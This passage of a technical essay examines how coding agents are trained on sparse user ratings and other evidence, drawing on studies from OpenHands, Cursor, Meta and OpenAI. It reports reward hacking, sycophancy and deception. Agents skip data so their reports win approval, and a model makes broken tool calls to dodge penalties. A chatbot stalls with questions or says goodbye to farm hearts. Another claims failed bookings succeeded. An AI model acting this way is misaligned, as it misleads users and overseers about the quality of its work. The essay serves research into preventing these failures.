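| Change in prediction (RUDDER, SPA-RL, AgentPRM) | Everything, for both kinds of rating | Training the critic, then one reading of the trace |
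| GiGPO and GraphHCA | Almost nothing | Seven more attempts, or 14 days of agent time, each with its own reward |
| HCAPO | Credit within approved episodes | One reading of the trace |
| GACA | The surprise scores, but no step credit to mix in | Almost none |
| Self-Credit | The agent's own citations in approved episodes | Writing the citations |

One reading is enough for the critic only if it makes a prediction after each step as it reads. If the developer instead prompts a language model afresh at each of the 400 steps, the model reads half a million tokens per prompt on average, or 200 million in total. Some methods in Zhang's survey ask a model to imagine how the episode would have gone without a given step. Doing this for every step requires reading the whole trace 400 times, and nobody can check the answers against a real run.

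The developer could create the missing attempts by restoring a copy of the customer's system at several points and letting the agent continue from each. Running four continuations from each of ten points takes about 40 days of agent time. No user will rate the 40 finished pipelines, so the method also needs an automatic check or a reward model. It might be worth doing for a few important failures, but not routinely.

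The developer can also compare similar situations across customers. Many migrations will run into the same error message about malformed records, so the developer can compare the ratings of episodes in which the agent logged the records with the ratings of those in which it skipped them. This doesn't require repeated attempts, but the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, agents may tend to skip records when the database is large, and large databases may lead to complaints for other reasons. Telling a success rate of 80% from one of 85% would still take about 900 correct ratings for each choice.

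One compromise is to divide the episode into phases instead of steps. With ten phases of 40 steps, the critic predicts the rating only at the start and after each phase, so it makes eleven predictions instead of 401. All steps in a phase share the same credit. If the predictions are exact, this removes nine tenths of the noise. The critic also has more evidence for each prediction, since the result of a phase, such as a migrated table, is easier to judge than a single line of code. However, if a user gives a thumbs-down for the lost records, 39 steps that didn't cause the loss share the blame with step 120. Given the results for GACA's fixed mixture, it also seems prudent to keep some of the uniform credit in case the critic predicts poorly, although nobody has tested which proportion works best on user ratings.

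### Dividing a rating that is wrong

All of this helps only if the rating reflects the quality of the work. In the original example, the user pressed thumbs-up without knowing about the lost records. Suppose the critic predicts such ratings perfectly. Before step 120, it predicts a thumbs-up with probability 0.80. At step 120, the agent skips the records, which avoids an error message the user would have seen, so the prediction rises to 0.88. The step gets a credit of +0.08, which is 40% of the episode's total of 0.20.

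Uniform credit would give the same expected push towards skipping records, because both methods are right on average about what earns a thumbs-up. But noise from the other 399 steps would hide that push for a long time. Dividing the rating precisely among the steps removes this noise, so the agent needs far fewer ratings to learn to skip records.

If skipping and logging lead to equally tidy reports, the expected credit for step 120 is zero, however precisely a method divides the rating. A critic may still give the step a low score because its language model learned from its training data, rather than from the user, that losing data is bad.

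A critic that predicts the quality of the work instead of the rating creates a new problem at the end of the episode. Suppose its estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.30 at step 120 and stays there. Step 120 correctly gets −0.50. Then the user presses thumbs-up, which counts as 1.00, so the last change is +0.70. The closing report gets this credit because it is the last thing the agent did, and the agent learns to write reports that win approval for bad work. The developer can prevent this by ignoring the last change, but then the user's rating doesn't affect the update for this episode, and the agent learns only from the critic.

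The −0.35 at the end of the four-step example is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the closing report was bad, that the critic missed an earlier fault, or that the user is hard to please. The rating alone is not enough to tell which, but a failed test, a record count or an angry message from the user partway through the work might be.

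## Adding evidence from within the episode

By the time a user rates a long task, there is usually other evidence of how well it went. Tests have passed or failed, the user may have written "no, the other table" on the first afternoon, and a colleague may have deleted half of the agent's code before accepting the rest. Such evidence is more common than ratings. The developers in Google's logs, for instance, wrote a dissatisfied message more than ten times as often as they rated a reply. This evidence also appears sooner after the decisions that caused it, so an error message at step 121 tells us more about step 120 than a rating given two days later. But none of these signals measures exactly what the agent's developer wants, and each has its own bias.

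### How much of the code survives

Programmers usually submit a batch of changes as a *pull request*, which colleagues review and then merge into the project or reject. Wang and colleagues at OpenHands consider a merge a coarse sign of success, because several conversations with the agent can contribute to the same pull request, and the user may replace much of the agent's code before anyone merges it. The merge would still mark every segment linked to the request as a success.

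They therefore trace each commit back to the segment that produced it and calculate *code survival*, the fraction of the segment's lines that remain in the final merged change:

$$\text{survival}(s_i)=\frac{\sum_c k_c}{\sum_c n_c}.$$

The sums run over the commits $c$ from segment $s_i$. Commit $c$ added or modified $n_c$ lines, and $k_c$ of these are in the merged version. If a segment added 200 lines in two commits and 150 of those lines reached the merged version, its survival is 0.75. If it is unclear which segment a commit came from, the segment gets no label.

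These labels were about as scarce as ratings. Of 151,837 segments from 38,241 real conversations, 5,349 (4%) had a survival label and 9,750 (6%) had a merge label, while users had answered OpenHands' request for star ratings in about 5% of sessions. To learn from the remaining segments, Wang and colleagues had o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, check each segment for 24 features, without giving it information on whether the code survived. Thirteen features are faults of the agent, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating the same failed action three times. Nine describe the user's next message, if there is one, including its tone and whether it corrects the agent or asks it to undo something. The other two are infrastructure failures.

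They then trained a critic with 4 billion parameters to predict each segment's features, and also its success where a label existed. The critic takes about one second per segment. o3 takes 17 seconds, so it would take a month to label the whole data set one segment at a time.

### How good the OpenHands critic is

The usual measure of such a critic is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where chance is 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45 on code survival and 0.48 on merges, so learning which attempts pass unit tests did not help them predict what real users kept. The best critic trained on real data scored 0.69 on survival, which is clearly better than chance, but it still ranked nearly a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

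The contribution of the 24 features is less clear. A critic trained on survival alone reached 0.65. Adding the features gave 0.69 when only full survival counted as success, but 0.54 when half the lines were enough and 0.51 when the critic had to predict the exact fraction. For merges, adding the features lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

The features helped more when the critic had to choose among several attempts at the same task. Wang and colleagues used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs scored by tests, and selected the 148 tasks on which some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed. Attempts picked at random solved 57.9% of these tasks. Those picked by the critic without the features solved 63.6%, and those picked by the best critic with the features solved 73.8%. The critic without the features did worse than random when choosing only among attempts by Claude Opus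 4.5, but did well on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had apparently learned to rely on habits of one model that did not indicate quality in the other.

To see whether the critic could improve an agent, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on 3,673 segments chosen in three ways and tested it on all 500 tasks of the benchmark.

| Training segments | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
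| Chosen at random | 46.2% |
| Rated best by the critic | 47.8% |
| Full code survival | 50.4% |

The model trained on examples the critic selected solved only six more tasks than the original model, which could easily be chance. The model trained on examples selected by actual survival solved 19 more, which is less likely to be chance. Real outcomes therefore seem worth collecting even when a critic can estimate them, although the experiment used them to filter training examples and not as a reward.

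All these labels describe what happened to code, so they are not evidence that the critic can predict a thumbs-up. In the earlier OpenHands study, star ratings had almost no correlation with whether users pushed the code. A developer could add thumbs ratings as another target for the critic, alongside the 24 features and code survival, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

Episode length is another obstacle. The critic accepts at most 64,000 tokens and cuts off the beginning of anything longer. That limit is enough for most of the OpenHands segments, which average 38,000 tokens. If the data migration produces a million tokens, the critic would receive roughly the last 26 of the migration's 400 steps, without the user's request or step 120.

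Code can also survive because nobody read it. The line that skips malformed records would be in the merged migration, so the segment's survival would be 1. The company's discovery nine days later would not change this, because the score compares the agent's code with the pull request as merged, not with the code in use a month later. In the OpenHands data, segments in which the agent took risky actions without permission succeeded more often than others by five percentage points, and those with unrequested features by four. This may be because users who let an agent do more also check less of its work.

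### What users write

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* reports that the success rate was 13 points lower when users asked the agent to undo or remove work, but only one point higher when they complained or expressed frustration. A user's next request may therefore be better evidence of whether the agent succeeded than how annoyed the user sounds.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 chatbot conversations for feedback. Later in the conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for OpenAI's annotators, who judged satisfaction without seeing ChatGPT's replies. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did much worse at detecting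 feedback. It found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Praise can also be a bad guide to what a model should learn. In one of the two collections of conversations, users often praised the chatbot for going along with attempts to make it break its rules. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model answer the original request twice, once without the complaint and once with it, and a reward model compared the two answers. The reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint only 19% of the time when it wasn't shown the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. In training, using the content of complaints helped on short questions but not on longer and more complex ones. They conclude that such feedback is informative about users but noisy as a learning signal.

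Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute this result to the judges. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong model asked to pick the better answer chose that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

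Their own measure is also biased. It uses a model to judge whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written with knowledge of the complaint, and its judgements agreed poorly with those of human annotators on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). The same comparison is more convincing on answers they had deliberately damaged, because they knew the right correction. On these answers, feedback raised the larger model's success from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

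The two findings are compatible. A correction is most valuable when it contains something the model could not have known, but then another model cannot tell that the corrected answer is better. For example, the user of the migration agent might write that records without a date belong to the company's oldest customers, which no critic could have inferred from the code. A developer who kept only the corrections that a critic recognized as improvements would discard the most useful ones.

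### Which replies should change the agent

A useful correction may apply only to the person who made it. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, a model classified 47.9% of complaints as applying to anyone who made the same request and the rest as personal, such as asking for a vegan version of a recipe.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each reply into its separate points and sorts these into three groups. A *Fix* is something every valid answer to the original request needed, such as "you lost 12,000 records" in the migration. A *Spec* is a refinement that only some users want, such as "name the tables in capitals". A *Null* gives no reliable direction, for example because it is vague or starts a new task, such as "now build me a dashboard". When a Qwen model sorted the points in real conversations, 19.4% were Fixes, 42.9% were Specs and 37.7% were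 Nulls. Treating every reply to the migration as a verdict on the agent's work would therefore mostly correct the agent for things that were not errors.

The SLIFT method trains two small add-ons to the same model. One learns the Fixes as default behaviour. The other checks whether a refinement applies and is still missing from the first one's answer. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised the Qwen model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while a method that learned from whole replies reached 49.6. With a second model, sending Fixes and Specs through the same add-on lowered the score by 2.2 points. The gains from real conversations were smaller. On held-out requests from real users, the second model's win rate against the logged answers rose by about one percentage point.

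Part of the explanation may be that simulated users give unrealistically good feedback. Li and colleagues found that feedback was fully usable (relevant, specific, actionable and clear about what was wrong) in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. The gap barely changed when they compared similar types of task. This matters because most of the experiments below use simulated users.

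### Crediting the work before each reply

A user's reply can also help with credit assignment, because it usually refers to what the agent has just done. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA). FACA splits an episode at the user's messages and scores each stretch of the agent's work by the message that follows. The score is +1 if the user confirms the work, ends the conversation or supplies information the agent asked for. It is −1 if the user challenges the work, asks for clarification or changes the goal, and 0 if the reply is vague.

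As in GRPO, the agent makes several attempts at the same task. FACA compares the score of the first stretch with the first stretches of the other attempts, the second with the other second stretches, and so on. For attempt $k$ and stretch $q$, the total advantage is

$$A_{k,q}=A_k^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda A_{k,q}^{\text{reply}},$$

where both terms are differences from the group's mean divided by its standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 so that the verified outcome of the task would dominate. Suppose that in six of eight attempts the user confirms the first stretch and in two the user challenges it. The reply term then adds 0.29 to every action in a confirmed first stretch and subtracts 0.87 from every action in a challenged one. It can also teach the agent something when all attempts succeed or all fail, in which case GRPO alone gives no signal. This happened in 39%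 of the groups with the smaller of their two models.

The tests of FACA used simulated customer service for airlines, shops, a bank and a telephone company. Across nine sets of tasks, the average success rate of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 34.7% with outcome credit alone to 40.6% with FACA, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 42.5% to 52.7%. Each figure is an average over three training runs. A further experiment, with one run per condition, tested whether the replies themselves caused the improvement.

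| Credit from replies (8-billion-parameter model) | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Assigned to the stretch just before the reply | 39.4% |
| Shifted by one stretch | 33.9% |
| Randomly positive or negative | 32.7% |
| Reversed | 15.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the telephone company, where the larger model's success rate on one set of tasks rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. In these tasks, the customer changes settings on their own phone and reports whether it worked, so their next message contains evidence about the agent's last instruction. An airline customer cannot see whether the agent has changed the booking correctly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that replies help when the user can see the effects of the agent's work, however long the conversation is.

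Real users are also harder to interpret than the ones in this experiment. The simulator privately sent the training software a label for whether it was confirming or challenging, so no model had to interpret its words. FACA also counts it against the agent when a user changes their mind. Like GRPO, it needs repeated attempts at the same task, so for a migration the developer would have to compare each reply with replies to similar work for other customers.

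### Users who thank the agent for failed work

Reading users' replies correctly is not enough if the users cannot see the result. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small Qwen models work for simulated users by day and trained them each night on the attempts a judge accepted. The study covered 127 such "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year. In some of them, the judge was a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction, not the work itself.

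An early version of this judge treated a polite "thanks for trying" as approval, even when the user added that they would look for the product themselves. A second version, trained on more examples of polite dissatisfaction, still made this mistake, and three of the five agents trained with it collapsed after learning from such reactions on the first night. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five agents trained with this version performed close to the level of agents trained on the true outcome. Their performance later declined, apparently because they had too few lessons, although most of the lessons were correct.

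The third version then judged customer service tasks in which the customer could see the conversation but not the company's database. It interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. These customers believed the agent had done what they asked, like the user who presses thumbs-up in the migration.

Such errors had serious consequences over many nights of training. Across 97 two-week lives on simulated shopping tasks, agents with a larger share of failures among their accepted attempts tended to do worse at the end (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp studied much smaller models than those behind commercial agents, and larger ones might tolerate more bad training examples. However, the 80% doesn't depend only on the agent's size, because a customer's reaction contains no information about the database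 if the customer has none.

### Using a correction as a target

A rating, a survival score or a reply reduced to +1 or −1 only makes the agent's past actions more or less likely. If the agent almost always skips malformed records, penalizing the skip at step 120 moves probability to every alternative, including bad ones such as inventing the missing dates. A user who gives a correction in words can specify the better action.

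Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to train on such corrections. Its example is an agent that tries to use a tool that does not exist. The agent receives the error "Tool not found", carries on and makes hundreds of valid tool calls, so the mistake hardly affects the reward for the whole episode. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistaken message, in this case a reminder with a list of the available tools. The same model, now reading the hint, assigns a lower probability to the missing tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with it, for that message only. The extra loss for turn $t$ has the form

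$$\mathcal L_t=\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t,w_{<i}),\;\pi_{\text{hint}}(\cdot\mid s_t,h,w_{<i})\bigr),$$

where $h$ is the hint, $w_{<i}$ is the part of the message before token $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The ordinary reward for the whole episode remains in place.

For step 120, the hint might be "Put records that do not parse in a separate table and mention them in the report". Suppose the agent does this 1% of the time without the hint and 90% of the time with it. The policy gradient can reinforce this action only after the agent tries it by chance, which happens in about one in a hundred episodes. With the hint, a single episode provides a target probability of 90% for this action, and the other 399 steps add no noise to this part of the update.

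The method can teach only what the model already does when reminded. It also requires someone to find the right turn and write the hint. That turn is easier to find when a missing tool causes an error, but the line at step 120 ran without one. Cursor used the method for several kinds of behaviour, from coding style to communication, but published no comparison of results with and without it.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang and Chen at OpenHands) automates the search for hints. After each action, a judge model reads what came next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output. It rates the action good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes a score. If the reply or output also contains a usable correction, the judge turns it into a hint. "Thanks, looks good" yields only a score, but an error message that points to a particular line can yield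 both. Training uses both because scores are available more often and hints are more detailed.

They tested this with three simulated users: a student who wanted homework that did not look written by AI, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The agent counted as having learned a user's preference once its first answer satisfied that preference in three consecutive sessions. This took an average of 10.3 sessions with both scores and hints, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. However, the preferences were simple matters of style. The teaching assistant counted any grading of at least 100 tokens as detailed, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!" The result therefore shows that the agent quickly learns what pleases users rather than how to do better work.

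Bad hints can be worse than none. With a larger model, choosing at random among several hints took 16.1 sessions, compared with 15.8 using only scores and about 12.5 when choosing the hint that least changed the model's likely next words. OpenClaw-RL also limits how much training can shift any one token's probability towards the hinted version, because some hints changed the probabilities so much that training became unstable.

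A separate experiment used tasks with verified outcomes. Adding the judge's scores for each step to the final reward raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that solved math problems with tools. For an agent that operated a graphical interface, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.33, but this test used the same tasks as training. The interface agent took at most 30 steps per task, so these results are weak evidence about episodes of 400 steps.

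### Costs and blind spots

These methods need fewer ratings but more computing, and how much more depends on how much of the episode the judge reads. If a million-token migration has 400 steps and the judge votes three times on each step, reading only that step and its result, it processes three million tokens. But if a step adds a line of code that skips bad records and the program then runs without errors, the step would look fine to a judge that does not know the company needs those records. Letting the judge read everything up to each step would take about 600 million tokens.

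Each source of evidence would also miss the fault in the migration for a different reason.

| Evidence | In the migration | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | All pass | Covers only what someone thought to test |
| Code survival | The faulty line reaches the merged version | Favours code that nobody read, and penalizes good code if the plan changes |
| User replies | "Thanks, looks great" | Reflects politeness and what the user can see |
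| Requests to undo work | None before the totals come out | Misses faults that nobody has found |
| Judge's score for each step | Probably positive | Ignores facts about the company that the trace does not contain |
| Later repairs | A new commit replaces the faulty line | Arrives late, if the developer can see it at all |

User replies are scarce in long delegated tasks, where they would help most. OpenHands users sent a median of ten messages per session, but someone who delegates a two-day migration may send none until the end. The whole episode is then a single segment, and FACA would give all 400 steps the same credit for the final reply, so it could not single out step 120. Even if the user wrote twice along the way, each reply would cover more than a hundred steps. For agents that work alone, most of the local evidence has to come from the software around them.

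Repairs made after the merge provide late but unusually precise evidence. When someone at the company replaces a faulty line, the version history identifies the commit that introduced it, and the agent's trace shows which step wrote that commit. The location of the repaired line is more useful than the percentage of the agent's code that survived a month after the merge, which would barely change if the agent had written 4,000 lines and the repair touched one.

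### Combining the evidence in the migration

Suppose the software around the agent counts the records before and after each stage of the new pipeline. An audit found that the counts differ in 60% of bad migrations and 2% of good ones, for example because the user asked the agent to remove duplicates. As in earlier examples, 80% of migrations are good, and users reject 5% of the good ones and approve 47.5% of the bad ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the work is good, based on the user's rating and the count check. That probability minus 80% can serve as the advantage for the whole episode.

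| Rating | Record counts | Probability of good work | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Not compared | 89% | +0.09 |
| Thumbs-up | Match | 95% | +0.15 |
| Thumbs-up | Differ | 21% | −0.59 |
| Thumbs-down | Match | 48% | −0.32 |
| Thumbs-down | Differ | 1% | −0.79 |

The rating still matters in every row. A thumbs-down with matching counts may mean that the new pipeline is too slow or that the agent renamed every table, and counts cannot detect either problem. The calculation assumes that errors in the rating are independent of errors in the count. This is reasonable if the user never sees the counts. But if the developer adds the user's thank-you message as a third piece of evidence, it will not be independent of the thumbs-up, because both come from the same reading of the same report. Counting them separately would make the developer too confident.

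In the migration, the user presses thumbs-up but the record counts differ, so the episode's advantage is −0.59. The counts for each stage show that the records disappeared during cleaning, and the trace shows that the agent wrote the code responsible at step 120. The developer can now divide the advantage according to how much each piece of evidence changes the predicted probability of good work. The mismatched counts lower that probability from 80% to 12%, so step 120 gets −0.68. The thumbs-up then raises it to 21%, so the closing report gets +0.09. The report would get +0.88 if the thumbs-up counted as proof of good work.

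The following result assumes that the developer takes a quarter of each step's credit from the whole episode and three quarters from these changes.

| Step | Rating only, uniform credit | Rating and record counts |
|---|---|---|
| Step 120 | +0.20 | −0.66 |
| Closing report | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Each of the other 398 steps | +0.20 | −0.15 |

The other steps still get a small share of blame, and the undeserved part, which is most of it, has to average out over many migrations. At step 120, the developer can also add a hint about keeping malformed records and train the agent towards how it behaves with the hint. Because the penalty and the hint depend on the same count, a false alarm would wrongly trigger both, so the developer should reserve hints for cases where the trace confirms the cause.

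The figures of 60% and 2% hold only for the version of the agent that the experts audited. If a later version replaces malformed records with blank rows, the counts will match even though the data are lost. Suppose the counts then differ in only 10% of bad migrations. A thumbs-up with matching counts would mean a 90% chance of good work, barely higher than with a thumbs-up alone. A developer using the old figures would still estimate the chance at 95%.

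## Training on live ratings and checking for exploitation

Error rates measured on one version of an agent may not hold for the next, and some companies release new versions several times a day, each trained on how users responded to the last few hours of the agent's work. This keeps the training data current, but it also gives training many chances to reinforce behavior that raises the model's reward without improving its work.

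### Two live loops at Cursor

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described such a loop for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the updated model through its benchmarks to catch serious regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Even with data this fresh, the reward is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

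Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. After training, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Cursor published no confidence intervals for these figures.

Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, is a much easier case. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that it handles over 400 million requests a day. The user sees the whole suggestion and accepts or rejects it within moments. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

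$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model does best to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next one takes up to two hours, in which Tab handles some 33 million requests. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Together, these figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28=1.01$) but had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

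A developer of migration agents gets 200 ratings from 10,000 episodes, and each episode takes two days.

### Episodes that outlast the model

The policy gradient requires episodes produced by the policy it is updating. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, so their feedback still applies to the current version or the one before. At Cursor's pace, a product would go through about ten checkpoints during a two-day migration, and more than fifty by the time someone traces the missing records, eleven days after the work began.

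Statisticians correct for such a mismatch with *importance weights*. An episode counts for more if the new policy is more likely to produce it than the old one was, and for less if it is less likely:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The environment's probabilities cancel, so the developer needs only the probability of each action under both policies. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), production systems log this probability when the agent acts and apply the correction during learning.

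The weights are right on average, but over a long episode they become extremely uneven. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of one step's ratio. If the steps are roughly independent, $\log w$ is the sum of $T$ such terms and has a variance of $Ts^2$. The average of $w$ over the old policy's episodes is 1. If $\log w$ follows a normal distribution, the average of $w^2$ is then $e^{Ts^2}$. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives

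$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}=\frac{(\mathbb E\,w)^2}{\mathbb E\,w^2}=e^{-Ts^2}.$$

With a spread of 0.05, the new policy typically makes each action about 5% more or less likely than the old one did. The table shows how much of the sample remains.

| Spread per step | 40 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.00001% |

At a spread of 0.10, 200 rated migrations provide about as much information as four fresh ones. A few episodes that happen to be likely under the new policy dominate the update, so most of the money the developer spent on the rest is wasted.

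How quickly the spread grows depends on the training. Suppose each checkpoint changes the log-probability of an action by about 0.02. If successive changes are unrelated, the spread after ten checkpoints is $0.02\sqrt{10}$, or 0.063, which leaves 20% of the sample. After 53 checkpoints, 0.02% remains. If all the changes go in the same direction, the spread reaches the last row of the table after only ten checkpoints. Even a spread of 0.05 may be optimistic, because an action can be hundreds of tokens long. For an action of 100 tokens, it allows a spread of only 0.005 per token.

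Developers often clip the ratios so that no action counts for much more than it did originally. Nie and colleagues do this in their version of GRPO. Clipping each step's ratio separately avoids the explosion, but it no longer corrects for the rest of the episode. For example, the new agent might have asked about the malformed records at step 120 and never reached the situations that followed, but the old agent's steps in those situations would still count.

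Faster software can't solve this problem either. OpenClaw-RL runs the judging and the training separately from the agent so that neither delays its replies, but the developer still has to wait for the user's verdict. A developer could release new versions less often. With one release a month, a failure that takes eleven days to surface would do so before the next release in almost two thirds of episodes.

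Developers can also use old ratings to train a reward model or critic, since whether a migration lost records doesn't depend on which version of the agent carried it out. But reward models go out of date as well. Nie and colleagues trained one on comparisons of chat replies collected up to September 2024. It picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of pairs from the September batch but only 57.5% of pairs from late December. A model whose training data included the December batch reached 74.2%. They also trained the same checkpoint on conversations with either the latest model or earlier ones. Using conversations with the latest model raised their measure of active users' engagement by 10.6% relative to using the older ones.

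### The thumbs signal in ChatGPT

The best-known failure of training on thumbs ratings is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

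An invented example shows how this can happen without any single change doing visible harm. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If either new signal is added alone at 20% of the total weight, the candid answer still wins by 0.06 ($0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.5$). A developer who tests the signals one at a time would therefore approve both, but if both are added at 20% each, the flattering answer wins by 0.08.

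OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on benchmarks, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users seemed to like it in the A/B test, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get thumbs-up, so good ratings provided little independent evidence.

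On Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or sycophancy even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI did not say how much of the shift came from the thumbs ratings rather than the other changes, so the case does not show what the ratings would have done on their own.

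### Exploits at Cursor and Meta

Composer learned to exploit weaknesses in how Cursor converted users' behaviour into a reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example with a broken tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Presumably, the penalties for failed attempts made valid calls on these tasks less likely and broken calls, which were never penalized, more likely. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

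In the other case Jackson and colleagues describe, part of the reward came from Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking them, and the rate of edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

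An agent can raise the survival rate of its edits by avoiding risky ones. Suppose 80 of 100 edits survive. If the agent skips the ten riskiest, four of which would have survived, the rate rises from 80% to 84%, although the agent has done less useful work. An agent trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could avoid penalties in a similar way. If the product asks for a rating only when the agent reports that it has finished, an agent with a failing migration can avoid a thumbs-down by continuing to ask questions and never finishing.

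Version 12 of Meta's model for its AI characters exploited a reward model. Nie and colleagues compare each new version with the previous one by having reward models choose between their replies. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons on user traffic. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing, and it used far more emojis. In the live A/B test, active users engaged 2.9% less, while the share of users who engaged at all hardly changed (+0.05%). Version 12 had won more comparisons on user traffic because the reward model overrated its replies. The main part of that reward came from annotators' comparisons, so the failure was not specific to thumbs ratings.

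In an earlier experiment at Meta, the reward model predicted users' reactions well, but the reactions were a poor goal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the Meta AI chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a reply with a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained for hearts, each model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave them. The researchers then trained three models that differed only in the weight of this prediction. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

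| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Predicted helpfulness | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, sometimes several times in a row. Both models trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) would call this feature-level exploitation, in which a model learns to produce a feature that merely correlated with reward in the training data.

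The 28% increase (confidence interval 19% to 37%) is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The interval treats every reply as independent, so it is too narrow if some users give many hearts. The increase is probably real, but it is weak evidence of better quality. Users exposed the problem with version 12 in a live test, for example, but they rewarded the chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

### Experiments on misleading users

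*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests the effects of training a chatbot on users' approval. The researchers had language models play the users, collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, and repeated the process with the new version. The chatbot was a small Llama model that its developers had already trained to be safe.

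One of their four settings closely resembles the migration. A user asks the chatbot to book a flight, for example, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. For instance, it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

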